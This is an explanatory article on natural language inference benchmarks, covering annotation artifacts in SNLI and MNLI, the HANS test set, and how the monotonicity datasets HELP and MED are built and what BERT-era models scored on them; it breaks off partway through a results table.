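# Logically controlled benchmarks for natural language inference: HELP, MED, ConjNLI, TaxiNLI and ConTRoL

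## What is natural language inference, and what does a high score on MNLI leave untested?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one piece of text follows from another. A system takes one text, the premise, as given and labels a second, the hypothesis, as entailment, contradiction or neutral. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment because it has to be true if the premise is. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it could be true or false given the premise. Some datasets merge contradiction and neutral into a single label, non-entailment.

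"Follows" has a looser meaning here than in logic. People assign most of the labels using ordinary knowledge of the world, and the labels depend a good deal on conventions. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if we assume both sentences are about the same boat; otherwise the pair is neutral. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) uses this pair to explain why labels in earlier datasets were unstable. The answer a dataset counts as correct is its gold label.

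Researchers took up NLI as a general test of language understanding because almost any question about meaning can be recast as a question about entailment. According to a survey by AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025), the task in its current form goes back to a 2004 proposal by Ido Dagan and Oren Glickman, and a series of public challenges followed from 2005 to 2011, with two labels at first and three from 2008. The datasets of that period were small. FraCaS, a hand-built collection from the 1990s that covers quantifiers, negation, comparatives and other topics in formal semantics, has 346 problems, which is enough to examine a system by hand but far too few to train a neural network.

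### How crowd workers wrote SNLI and MNLI

Bowman and colleagues solved the problem of size by paying people to write sentences. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), they recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them photo captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote three new ones: one that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions included the three example sentences about the dogs. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs this way. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label, and the gold label was the one that at least three of the five people chose, counting the writer's label. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and about 2% had no majority.

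Photo captions are a narrow kind of English. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) therefore repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides, telephone conversations and the report of the 9/11 Commission. The resulting dataset, MultiNLI (MNLI), has 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. Five genres occur only in the development and test data, so that researchers can check how well a model handles unfamiliar styles.

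The method produces fluent sentences and balances the three labels, and annotators agreed on MNLI about as often as on SNLI. But workers could write any sentence that fitted the label, without having to include a particular kind of inference. For example, they could quickly produce a false sentence by adding "not" to a true one.

Scores on MNLI rose quickly. The best model that Williams and colleagues tried in 2017 got about 72%. By 2019 BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, got 84% after fine-tuning (further training) on MNLI's labelled examples. Crowd workers got about 92%. A year later researchers described the best models as at or above human level.

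### Answering without the premise

If the items in a dataset test inference, a model that never sees the premise should do no better than always guessing the most common label. This majority baseline is about 35% on SNLI and MNLI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MNLI test sets.

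Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of check on ten datasets and argued that every new dataset should come with one. Their hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline on six of the ten. The relative gain was largest on SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%) and also large on MNLI (55.5% against 35.5%), the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written on request. On four others, including one where rules produced most of the variation and workers only supplied labels, the model learned nothing beyond the most common label. But automatic construction does not always prevent hypotheses from giving away the label. On a dataset that a program generated from templates, the hypothesis-only model reached 86.6%, higher than any published result for models that saw both texts. The majority baseline was 65.4%.

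The cues are easy to recognise once one looks for them. Gururangan and colleagues measured which words go with which label:

- "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" point to contradiction. So does "sleeping", which conflicts with nearly any activity in a photo, and so does "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs.
- Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" point to entailment. Both occur in the example that the workers had read in their instructions.
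- Purpose clauses and added adjectives point to neutral, and the instructions had an example of a purpose clause too ("to catch a stick").

The length of the hypothesis also helps predict the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. The paper that introduced MNLI had already reported that 48% of development items containing a negation are contradictions, compared with about a third overall.

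None of this proves that a model that reads both texts uses the cues. To test that, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three strong models of the time scored 77.0% on MNLI's matched test set, with 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. These models probably relied on cues for a good part of their score, though 64.1% is still well above the majority baseline. Some of the gap may also arise because items without a giveaway word are more difficult in other ways. Items with cues can still be valid, since a model should know, for example, that a dog is an animal. The problem is that cue words are unevenly spread across the labels. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would not fix this, because "no" would then be a sign of the other two labels.

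In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the words that a hypothesis-only model associated most with contradiction were again "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypotheses written by language models also contain such cues. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did better on those of other models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' writing shares some patterns.

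### Word overlap and the HANS test set

A hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect cues that lie in the relation between the two texts, the most obvious of which is shared vocabulary. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were answering entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis was in the premise. This heuristic gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

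They tested this heuristic along with two narrower versions of it. One treats any unbroken stretch of the premise as entailed, so it predicts that "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced". The other does the same for any complete grammatical unit, so it predicts that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept". Their test set, HANS, has 10,000 template-generated pairs for each of the three heuristics, and the heuristic gives the right answer for half of them. HANS uses two labels, so random guessing scores 50%.

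BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI, got 95% to 99% of the entailed HANS items right. On the non-entailed items, it scored 16% for word overlap, 4% for unbroken stretches and 16% for grammatical units. It got none right when the premise and hypothesis differed only in who did what to whom ("The senators mentioned the artist", "The artist mentioned the senators"). Three older models did worse than BERT on the non-entailed word-overlap items.

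People also found HANS harder than MNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers scored nearly the same on entailed and non-entailed items, so the human errors do not seem to come from the same heuristic as the models' errors.

The cause seems to be mostly the training data. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in MNLI's training set that support the overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can keep the heuristic and handle them with one more shortcut. Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data raised BERT's score on HANS to nearly 100%. Some of that gain came from familiarity with the templates, since results were mixed on sentence types held out of training.

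BERT's accuracy on MNLI itself went from 84.1% to 84.4%, so a model that follows the overlap heuristic and one that has largely dropped it can score practically the same there.

*UNMASK* (2026) reports the same contrast. A BERT model with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap items in HANS, with a margin of error as large as the 9.5%. Training designed to counter surface cues raised accuracy on those HANS items to 54.3%, again with wide variation, while MNLI accuracy was 83.7%.

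BERT is old and small, so its failures on HANS are not evidence about current models. But it is still unclear how models get their MNLI answers. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) notes that models keep much more of their accuracy on corrupted text from MNLI than on corrupted text from Adversarial NLI, a later dataset whose writers tried to fool a model. A search of the training text of OLMo, an open language model, gives little support to the idea that this is because large language models saw MNLI during pretraining. The search found premises for 21% of MNLI items, against more than 70% in two parts of Adversarial NLI, and long hypotheses for only 1% to 4% in either dataset. The accuracy on corrupted MNLI text is therefore more likely to come from cues that survive the corruption.

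### What the two corpora hardly contain

Cues can inflate a model's score. Some kinds of inference are also so rare in these corpora that getting them wrong barely lowers the score.

Williams and colleagues found quantifiers such as "all", "few" and "some" in 63% of MNLI's development items and negation in 31%, and their models did about as well on those items as on the rest. These results don't show that MNLI tests quantifiers and negation thoroughly, because an item can contain such a word without its answer depending on it.

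In *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) searched MNLI's training set for downward inferences, in which replacing a phrase with a more specific one produces a sentence that still follows from the original. For example, "No racin' on the Range" entails "No horse racing is allowed on the Range". They found 77, about one item in 5,100, although 1,700 items have "no" or "never" in both the premise and the hypothesis. On a test set with the same mix, a model that got every downward inference wrong would lose about 0.02 percentage points of accuracy.

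*HELP* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper, attributes the shortage partly to how researchers collect data. Such inferences are hard to explain to crowd workers with no training in semantics, and experts are too expensive to write them in bulk.

Conjunctions, too, often appear in examples without affecting the inference. About 30% of SNLI items contain one. In *CONJNLI*, Saha, Nie and Bansal (2020) read a random 100 of these and found that in 72 the joined phrases were the same in both texts, as in "Man and woman sitting on the sidewalk" and "Man and woman are sitting". A model can label that pair correctly without understanding "and". They found almost no examples where "and" does not have its logical meaning, as in "a total of five men and women".

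In *TaxiNLI*, Joshi, Aditya and colleagues (2020) took a broader inventory, labelling 10,071 MNLI items with the types of reasoning each requires. Only 19 required taxonomic inference, which depends on what kind of thing something is (a pansy is a flower, so whoever steps on a pansy steps on a flower). The dataset is named for its taxonomy of 15 reasoning types, not for taxonomic inference, which is one of the rarest of them.

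### What "controlled" means in the five datasets

If an average score hides how a model does on particular inferences, the obvious remedy is to build or select items that test them. HELP and MED do this for monotonicity, ConjNLI for conjunctions, and TaxiNLI for reasoning types. *Natural Language Inference in Context* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) added ConTRoL, which consists of exam questions about long passages. All five give more control than MNLI over what an item tests, but the amount and kind of control differ a lot.

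| Dataset | Built by | Year | Size | Labels | Source of text | What is controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELP | Yanaka and colleagues | 2019 | About 36,000 pairs | Entailment, neutral | Parallel Meaning Bank, a corpus with detailed grammatical annotation | The change between premise and hypothesis; a logical rule sets the label |
| MED | Yanaka and colleagues | 2019 | 5,382 pairs | Entailment, non-entailment | Parallel Meaning Bank, linguistics publications, older test sets | The type of inference; in the crowdsourced part, a rule sets the label and workers check it |
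| ConjNLI | Saha and colleagues | 2020 | 1,623 pairs (623 development, 1,000 test) | All three | Wikipedia | One joined phrase removed, added or replaced; experts set the label |
| TaxiNLI | Joshi and colleagues | 2020 | 10,071 pairs | All three, from MNLI | MNLI | Nothing in the text; annotators mark the reasoning types |
| ConTRoL | Liu and colleagues | 2020 | 8,325 pairs on 1,970 passages | All three | Practice exams | Expert-written questions; test items sorted by reasoning type |

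HELP has the tightest control. A program changes a phrase in an existing sentence, and the label follows from monotonicity, which determines what replacements each position in a sentence allows. No person judges each pair. For most of MED, workers supplied the new phrase, which makes the English more natural, and other workers judged the result. The researchers kept a pair only if all three judges agreed with the monotonicity label.

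ConjNLI applies fixed edits to sentences, but the same edit can lead to different labels. Dropping half of an "and" phrase usually leaves a true sentence. Dropping "and 9 seconds" from a running time of "9 minutes and 9 seconds" leaves a false one, at least on the literal reading used in ConjNLI. Two experts therefore labelled every pair, and the dataset includes only the pairs on which they agreed.

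TaxiNLI provides a different kind of control. It allows a model to be scored separately on each slice of MNLI, a subset of items that share a reasoning type, but it leaves the sentences unchanged, along with any cues they contain. The scores show where a model fails, but they are weaker evidence about why it succeeds. For instance, a large share of the items that require reasoning about negation are contradictions, so a model that answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears will score well on that slice.

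ConTRoL is the least tightly controlled of these benchmarks. Liu and colleagues took its questions from exams for police recruits, medical applicants and job candidates. They chose exams because experts write the questions, and they hoped this would avoid the habits of hurried crowd workers. The answers "true", "false" and "cannot say" correspond directly to the three labels. But the premises average 452 words, against 22 in MNLI, and a single question can require several kinds of reasoning. Liu and colleagues classified such questions by the most prominent kind, so we can't tell from a wrong answer which step failed.

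## How do HELP and MED turn the logic of quantifiers into test items?

Both datasets rest on monotonicity, a property of words such as "some" and "no" that determines whether a true sentence must stay true when one of its phrases becomes more general or more specific. If some nurses went on strike, then some hospital workers did. If no nurses went on strike, then no night nurses did, but other hospital workers may have. A program can label pairs like these using only rules for "some" and "no" and the facts that night nurses are nurses and nurses are hospital workers.

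### Determiners as relations between sets

"Some", "no", "every" and "most" are determiners, words that combine with a noun to form a phrase such as "every nurse". Logicians treat a determiner as a relation between two sets. The noun supplies the first set, and the rest of the sentence supplies the second. "Every nurse smokes" is true if the set of nurses lies entirely inside the set of smokers. "Some nurses smoke" is true if the two sets overlap, and "No nurses smoke" is true if the sets have no members in common.

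The two sets are the determiner's arguments, and each argument has its own direction of monotonicity. A determiner Q is upward monotone in its second argument if a true statement Q(A, B) stays true when any superset of B replaces B, and downward monotone if it stays true when any subset of B does. The definitions for the first argument are the same, except that A changes and B stays fixed.

The table shows the directions that Yanaka and colleagues use in MED. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) gives the same directions for "every", "some", "no", "most" and "exactly three".

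| Determiner | True when | First argument (noun) | Second argument (rest of sentence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| every | A lies inside B | Downward | Upward |
| some | A and B overlap | Upward | Upward |
| no | A and B do not overlap | Downward | Downward |
| few | The overlap of A and B is small | Downward | Downward |
| most | More of A is inside B than outside it | Neither | Upward |
| exactly three | The overlap has three members | Neither | Neither |

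The entries for "every" follow from its definition: "every A is B" means that the set A lies inside the set B. Any part of A then also lies inside B, so the first argument is downward. A also lies inside any set that contains B, so the second argument is upward. Both arguments can change at once, so "Every person bought a movie ticket" entails "Every young person bought a ticket". This entailment requires "every" to be true when A is empty. Aristotle took "all A are B" to imply that some As exist, and on that reading the conclusion could be false if there were no young people. MED's table follows modern logic, which drops that implication.

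"Most" is neither upward nor downward in its first argument. If six of a hospital's ten nurses smoke, the four who don't could be the night nurses, and the hospital could have a hundred other workers who don't smoke either. So "most nurses smoke" entails neither "most night nurses smoke" nor "most hospital workers smoke". "Most" is upward in its second argument, because if most nurses smoke, then most nurses smoke or drink. "Exactly three" combines "at least three", which is upward in both arguments, with "at most three", which is downward in both, so replacing either argument with a more general or more specific term can make a true sentence false.

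The downward entry for the first argument of "few" is open to dispute, because *Monotonicity Marking from Universal Dependency Trees* (Chen and Gao, 2021) lists that argument as having no direction. The sources probably differ because "few" can mean either a small number or a small share. Suppose five of a school's 200 students fail an exam, and all five are in a remedial class of six. "Few students failed" is true on either reading. "Few remedial students failed" is true if "few" means a small number, as the downward entry requires, but false if it means a small share. Both sources treat the second argument as downward, so the dispute matters only for items that change the noun after "few".

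"Many" has the same two readings. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (Choi, 2026) cites "many" and "only" as words whose direction semanticists have not settled, but MED's table has "many" as upward in both arguments. A rule can label thousands of pairs consistently, but for a few determiners the rule depends on which theory is chosen.

### How nested operators reverse polarity

Many other words have a direction. MED's list of downward operators includes negation ("not", "never"), verbs ("deny", "avoid"), nouns ("lack of"), adverbs ("hardly", "rarely"), prepositions ("without") and conditionals ("if", "unless"). For example, "Tom hardly ever listens to music" entails "Tom hardly ever listens to rock 'n' roll".

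When one operator stands inside the argument of another, their directions combine. The resulting direction at a given position is its polarity. The whole sentence counts as upward. On the path from there down through the grammatical structure to a phrase, each downward argument reverses the direction and each upward argument leaves it unchanged. An even number of reversals gives upward polarity and an odd number gives downward polarity, unless the path passes through an argument with no direction, such as the noun after "most". Both kinds of replacement are unsafe everywhere inside such an argument.

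HELP contains the premise "If there's no water, there's no whisky" and the hypothesis "If there's no facility, there's no whisky". The wording is odd, presumably because the program took "water" in the sense of a water supply, which is a kind of facility. If we accept that, the inference is valid, and it goes through two reversals:

1. "No" is downward, so "There's no facility" entails "There's no water". The sentence with the more general word makes the stronger claim.
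2. The clause after "if" is also a downward position, where a stronger condition may replace a weaker one. If we will go on a picnic provided that it is fine, then we will go provided that it is fine and warm.
3. "There's no facility" may therefore replace "There's no water" after "if". To check this directly, suppose there is no facility. Then there is no water, and by the premise there is no whisky.

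"Water" has upward polarity here even though it directly follows "no". "Whisky" also follows "no" but has downward polarity, because the clause after the comma is an upward position of "if" and "no" causes the only reversal. The premise therefore entails "If there's no water, there's no malt whisky".

A word can also be under more reversals. In "No student refused to dance without shoes", an example from Chen and Gao, "shoes" is under "no", "refused" and "without". Three reversals give downward polarity, so the sentence entails "No student refused to dance without red shoes". Most readers will need a moment to see this, but the procedure is the same as for one reversal.

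Polarity belongs to a position in a sentence, so finding a word such as "no" or "every" somewhere in the sentence isn't enough to determine it. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, measured this with a rule-based program that looks for such operators. The program put 43% of MED's upward items in another class when it classified each sentence as a whole, but 13% when it determined the direction at the edited phrase. At the edited phrase, it agreed with MED's class on 88% of all items, after two rounds of revision against MED itself.

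HELP and MED categorize double reversals differently. The HELP paper lists the water example under "downward", although the polarity of "water" is upward. HELP's category seems to follow the operator closest to the phrase, in this case "no". MED tags items with more than one reversal as "reverse", and all 240 of them count as upward. This difference doesn't affect the labels, since both datasets' labels are based on the number of reversals. But some of HELP's "downward" items would be "upward" in MED, so the two sets of counts aren't strictly comparable.

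### The forerunners: FraCaS and the GLUE diagnostics

Linguists had written test items of this kind long before 2019, but not many. FraCaS has 80 problems on quantifiers, and Yanaka and colleagues counted 37 that test monotonicity. One has the premise "At most ten commissioners spend time at home" and the hypothesis "At most ten female commissioners spend time at home".

The GLUE diagnostics came out in 2018 as part of GLUE, a collection of language tasks with a public leaderboard. According to AL Jallad and colleagues, they contain 1,104 pairs in four broad categories: word meaning, sentence structure, logic, and knowledge of the world. Many pairs appear in both orders. For example, "Everyone has a set of principles to live by" entails the same sentence with "someone", but the reverse pair is neutral. Yanaka and colleagues found 93 items on monotonicity in the set.

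FraCaS and the GLUE diagnostics also sort such items by different criteria. FraCaS calls a problem upward if the edit makes a phrase more general and downward if more specific, whereas GLUE classifies it by the phrase's position. Suppose "at most ten female commissioners" in the premise becomes "at most ten commissioners" in the hypothesis. This is an upward problem under the FraCaS criterion, because the phrase gets more general, but a downward problem under the GLUE criterion, and the correct answer is that the hypothesis does not follow. MED adopts the GLUE criterion, and Yanaka and colleagues reclassified the items they took from both collections.

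Like FraCaS, the GLUE diagnostics are too small to train a neural network. In 2018, Atticus Geiger and colleagues generated about 500,000 sentence pairs with several quantifiers each, such as "Every dwarf licks no rifle" and "No ugly dwarf licks some rifle". By design, these can be solved without knowledge of word meanings, so a model could learn them without learning that a more general noun can replace a more specific one. HELP was an attempt to build a dataset that was large enough for training and also required word knowledge.

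### How a program built HELP

The source sentences come from the Parallel Meaning Bank, a collection of texts from many genres with three kinds of annotation that the program needs: a tag for each word's semantic role, a full grammatical analysis, and each word's sense in WordNet. WordNet is a dictionary database that arranges nouns and verbs by kind, so "sunflower" comes under "flower". Yanaka and colleagues used 5,000 fully human-checked documents and 5,000 partly human-checked ones. They left out sentences of five or fewer words to avoid very easy inferences.

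The program first uses the semantic tags to find operators. One tag covers "all", "every", "each" and "and"; another covers "some", "several" and "or"; others cover negation, "both", "many" and "few", and conditionals. The program then uses the grammatical analysis to identify each operator's arguments and check whether a higher operator reverses their polarity. In "Tom bought some flowers for Mary", "flowers" is an argument of "some" and no higher operator reverses its polarity, so its polarity is upward.

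Next, the program either replaces a word in the phrase with a more general or more specific one from WordNet, or deletes part of the phrase, such as an adjective or one half of an "and" or "or" phrase. In the example, "flowers" becomes "Mexican sunflowers". Where the partly checked documents don't give a word's sense, the Lesk algorithm selects a likely one by comparing dictionary definitions with the surrounding text.

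The label then follows from the polarity and the kind of change:

| Polarity of the position | Hypothesis has the more general phrase | Hypothesis has the more specific phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | Entailment | Neutral |
| Downward | Neutral | Entailment |

Finally, the program swaps premise and hypothesis to get a second pair. "Tom bought some Mexican sunflowers for Mary" entails "Tom bought some flowers for Mary", and the swapped pair is neutral. HELP has no contradictions because the method produces pairs in which one sentence entails the other, so both are true whenever the stronger one is.

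The swap also controls for word overlap, one of the surface cues that inflate scores on MNLI. The two pairs contain exactly the same words, so a model that only measures overlap can't tell them apart. But if most positions in a dataset are downward, a longer and more specific hypothesis will usually be an entailment, and a model could learn that cue without using the operators.

Most positions in HELP are in fact downward, at least by its own classification:

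| Category | Pairs | Share | Example of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 7,784 | 21% | "some Mexican sunflowers" / "some flowers" |
| Downward | 21,192 | 58% | "If there's no water" / "If there's no facility" |
| Non-monotone | 1,105 | 3% | "both tragedy and comedy" / "both tragedy and drama" |
| Conjunction | 6,076 | 17% | "removed his glasses" / "removed his glasses and rubbed his eyes" |
| Disjunction | 438 | 1% | "The trees are barren" / "The trees are barren or bear only small fruit" |

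The last two categories test the same kind of reasoning with "and" and "or". Adding an "and" phrase makes a claim more specific, so removing the glasses doesn't entail removing them and rubbing one's eyes. Adding an "or" phrase makes a claim more general, so the longer sentence about the trees does follow. Only 438 pairs test disjunction.

Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) released the generating code and data, so other researchers can rebuild HELP from version 2.1.0 of the Parallel Meaning Bank. Researchers still use the method. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) describes a set of Japanese problems that initially had 559 "yes" answers and only 104 "unknown" ones. The researchers used monotonicity to create more "unknown" items, because replacing a phrase in an upward position with a more specific one gives a sentence that may or may not be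 true. They kept only the examples that sounded natural.

### How workers and linguists supplied the items in MED

The larger of MED's two parts starts from the same corpus as HELP, again with sentences of more than five words, but people write the new phrases. A parser analyses each sentence, and ccg2mono, a program by Hai Hu and Lawrence Moss, marks the polarity of every phrase. Chen and Gao describe ccg2mono as passing through the grammatical tree twice, first up from the words to record the direction of each operator, then down from the top to work out the polarity at each point.

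In a trial with 500 sentences, Yanaka and colleagues found 17 expressions, such as "every one" and "no time", that were too general to rephrase naturally. They removed sentences with these expressions and looked for downward operators, ending up with 1,485 upward and 1,982 downward examples.

Workers saw a sentence with one phrase underlined and wrote three more specific replacements for that phrase. The instructions suggested adding a modifier, adding an "and" phrase or choosing a more specific word. The workers did not need to know what monotonicity is. Unlike the writers of SNLI and MNLI, they also did not need to know which label their sentence would get. 128 workers wrote 15,339 hypotheses.

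Every edit made a phrase more specific, so the label at this stage depended only on polarity. All downward pairs were entailments, and all upward pairs were non-entailments. Three workers from another group then judged each pair without relying on this rule, and the researchers kept the 3,354 pairs where all three agreed with the rule's label.

To break the link between direction and label, Yanaka and colleagues swapped premise and hypothesis where this reversed the answer. The answer stays the same for some pairs, such as "Tom is no longer a child" and "Tom is no longer a kid", which entail each other. One crowdworker had extended "The moon has no atmosphere" with "and the gravity force is too low". The new clause falls outside the scope of "no", so the longer sentence entails the shorter one. Reversing the label automatically would have marked that valid inference as a non-entailment. The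 researchers left such pairs unswapped. The crowdsourced part came to 4,068 items.

The smaller part has 1,314 items: 1,184 from 11 linguistics publications, 93 from the GLUE diagnostics and 37 from FraCaS. The linguistics items are often harder to follow because linguists wrote them to examine a theory. One has the premise "None of the sopranos sang with fewer than three of the tenors" and the hypothesis "None of the sopranos sang with fewer than three of the male singers". "None" and "fewer than" each reverse the direction of inference, and the two reversals cancel, so the more general "male singers" may replace "tenors".

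Some of the GLUE items were labelled contradiction. MED merges that label with neutral into a single label, non-entailment. GLUE's documentation suggests this merger for anyone who wants to avoid arguments about whether two sentences describe the same thing, as in the sunken boat example.

The full dataset has this composition:

| Polarity of the edited phrase | Entailment | Non-entailment | Total |
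|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 628 | 1,192 | 1,820 |
| Downward | 2,072 | 1,198 | 3,270 |
| Non-monotone | 15 | 277 | 292 |
| Total | 2,715 | 2,667 | 5,382 |

These counts come from the paper. Choi found 1,818 upward and 3,272 downward items in the downloadable file, which differ too little from the paper's counts to affect any result.

The two labels are almost equally common overall, so always giving the same answer scores about 50%. But nearly two thirds of upward items are non-entailments, and nearly two thirds of downward items are entailments. A model that ignored the operators and treated every position as downward would get almost all the downward items right and almost all the upward items wrong, for about 60% overall. Only separate scores for the two directions would show that it fails on upward items.

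A model's accuracy on the non-monotone items alone reveals little about its reasoning, because always answering non-entailment gets 95% of them right. That is the correct answer whether the hypothesis is more general or more specific, except in 15 items that replace a word with a synonym. All but two of the non-monotone items come from the linguistics publications and older test sets.

MED also has six tags for particular features, and an item can have more than one:

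- **Lexical knowledge** marks items that depend on how word meanings are related, such as rock 'n' roll being music. The paper gives a total of 2,073 for this tag, but its results by tag cover only 1,402 such items.
- **Reverse** (240 items) marks phrases under more than one reversal.
- **Conjunction** (283) and **disjunction** (254) mark edits with "and" or "or". "Every man sang" entails "Every man sang or danced".
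- **Conditionals** (149) marks hypotheses with "if", "unless" or a "when" that could be replaced by "if". A "when" that refers to a single past event, as in "When she came back from the trip, she bought a gift", doesn't count.
- **Negative polarity items** (338) marks hypotheses with words such as "any" and "ever", which normally need a downward position. "No one will ever succeed" is good English and "Someone will ever succeed" isn't.

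The last tag is useful because "any" and "ever" are clues to the direction, and a model might use them to recognise a downward position without working out the scope of the operator. Of the 338 items, 266 are downward and 64 are upward, so the clue is informative but not completely reliable.

### Why HELP is for training and MED is for testing

Yanaka and colleagues built HELP to find out whether models did badly on downward inferences because they had seen too few examples or because their design was unsuited to the task. Answering that takes tens of thousands of examples, so the researchers generated them automatically. As a result, some WordNet replacements read badly, as "facility" does in the water example, and no person checked each label. The researchers accepted these flaws for training data. A model can still learn a general pattern from a large set with some odd sentences in it.

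Odd sentences and wrong labels do more damage in a test set than in training data, since a model may lose a point for a sensible answer. MED therefore has far fewer items than HELP but more human input. Workers made edits that a program limited to WordNet and deletion would not produce, such as changing "a girlfriend" to "a girlfriend taller than me". MED uses 4,023 different words, and its vocabulary overlaps 95% with MNLI's, so unfamiliar words are unlikely to explain many errors by a model trained on MNLI.

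HELP labels each pair as entailment or neutral, which are two of MNLI's three labels, so researchers can add HELP's pairs to MNLI's training set without relabeling them. HELP's pairs then make up about 9% of the combined data.

HELP and MED both draw sentences from the Parallel Meaning Bank, which is a weakness when they are used together. Yanaka and colleagues put the overlap between the two vocabularies at 15.2%, but that figure is for individual words, so a model trained on HELP may still have seen some of the sentences behind MED's crowdsourced items. MED's items from linguistics publications, FraCaS and GLUE don't have this problem, so it makes sense to score them separately.

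## Do models follow quantifiers in both directions, or only the usual one?

In 2019 most models handled upward inferences better than downward ones, often by a wide margin. BERT fine-tuned on MNLI got 82.7% of MED's upward items right but only 22.8% of the downward ones. Yanaka and colleagues also tested four older neural networks trained on SNLI. Because MED has only two labels, the researchers counted "contradiction" answers as non-entailment.

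| Model | Training data | Upward (%) | Downward (%) | All items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | None | 65.5 | 63.3 | 50.4 |
| BiMPM | SNLI | 53.5 | 57.6 | 54.6 |
| ESIM | SNLI | 71.1 | 45.2 | 53.8 |
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI | 66.1 | 42.1 | 51.4 |
| KIM | SNLI | 78.8 | 30.3 | 48.0 |
| BERT | SNLI | 50.1 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| BERT | MNLI | 82.7 | 22.8 | 44.7 |

The more common label is non-entailment for upward items and entailment for downward items, so each direction has its own baseline. No model reached the baseline for downward items, and models that did well on upward items tended to do badly on downward ones. KIM, which draws on a database of word relations, got only 30.3% of the downward items right, so a lack of vocabulary was probably not the main problem.

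BERT's 22.8% on downward items is far below the roughly 50% that guessing would give, so the model must have been using some regularity in the sentences that gives the wrong answer on these items. Reversing all its downward answers would give 77.2%, close to its upward score. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models*, take this pattern as a sign that models trained on MNLI treat every position as upward. Doing so barely lowers their scores on MNLI, which has very few downward inferences.

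But a model could get much the same scores through a cruder habit of answering "entailment" when the hypothesis only drops words from the premise and "non-entailment" when it adds some. Items with "or" help to distinguish the two habits, because adding an "or" phrase makes a sentence longer but more general. "Every man sang" entails "Every man sang or danced", and a model that treated every position as upward and understood "or" would get this right. BERT got only 4.2% of the 96 upward "or" items right, but 80.4% of the 138 downward ones, where the shorter sentence follows from the longer one. For these items at least, BERT seems to have relied on length or word overlap, as it did on HANS.

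Cues in the hypothesis may also have lowered the downward score. A BERT model that saw only the hypotheses scored 24.4% on MED overall and 18.3% on downward items. A score this far below 50% on a balanced two-label test means that the hypotheses carry information about the labels, although Yanaka and colleagues concluded that the labels can't be predicted from the hypotheses alone. In MNLI, negation and added modifiers are signs that a hypothesis does not follow. Many of MED's entailed hypotheses have both, so the cues that a model learns from MNLI lead it to wrong answers on MED.

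### What training on HELP changed

Adding HELP's 36,000 pairs to the MNLI training data raised BERT's accuracy on MED from 44.7% to 71.6%. Accuracy on downward inferences rose from 22.8% to 70.3%, while accuracy on upward inferences fell from 82.7% to 76.0%. A version trained on the same data but shown only the hypothesis reached 41.1%, so the 71.6% score depends partly on seeing the premise.

MED's items from linguistics publications and older test sets are a fairer test than its crowdsourced items, which share their source with HELP. BERT's downward accuracy on the fairer items rose from 33.8% to 69.5%, so familiar source sentences can't explain most of the downward gain. But upward accuracy on the same items fell from 74.5% to 60.8%, leaving an overall gain of only 6.7 percentage points, compared with 33.4 on the crowdsourced part.

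In the HELP paper, Yanaka and colleagues also used the GLUE diagnostics, which they scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient. This measures how closely a model's answers track the gold labels. For two labels, let TP and TN be the numbers of entailments and non-entailments that the model gets right, FP the number of non-entailments it calls entailments, and FN the number of entailments it misses. The coefficient is then

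(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A generalised version handles three labels. The table below shows the coefficient multiplied by 100, so perfect answers score 100 and answers unrelated to the labels score 0. With two labels, −100 means every answer is wrong. Unlike accuracy, the coefficient gives no credit for always choosing the most common label.

| BERT's training data | Upward (30 items) | Downward (30) | Non-monotone (22) | Conjunction (32) | Disjunction (38) | Accuracy on MNLI (%) |
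|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 50.4 | −67.5 | 23.1 | 52.5 | −6.1 | 84.6 |
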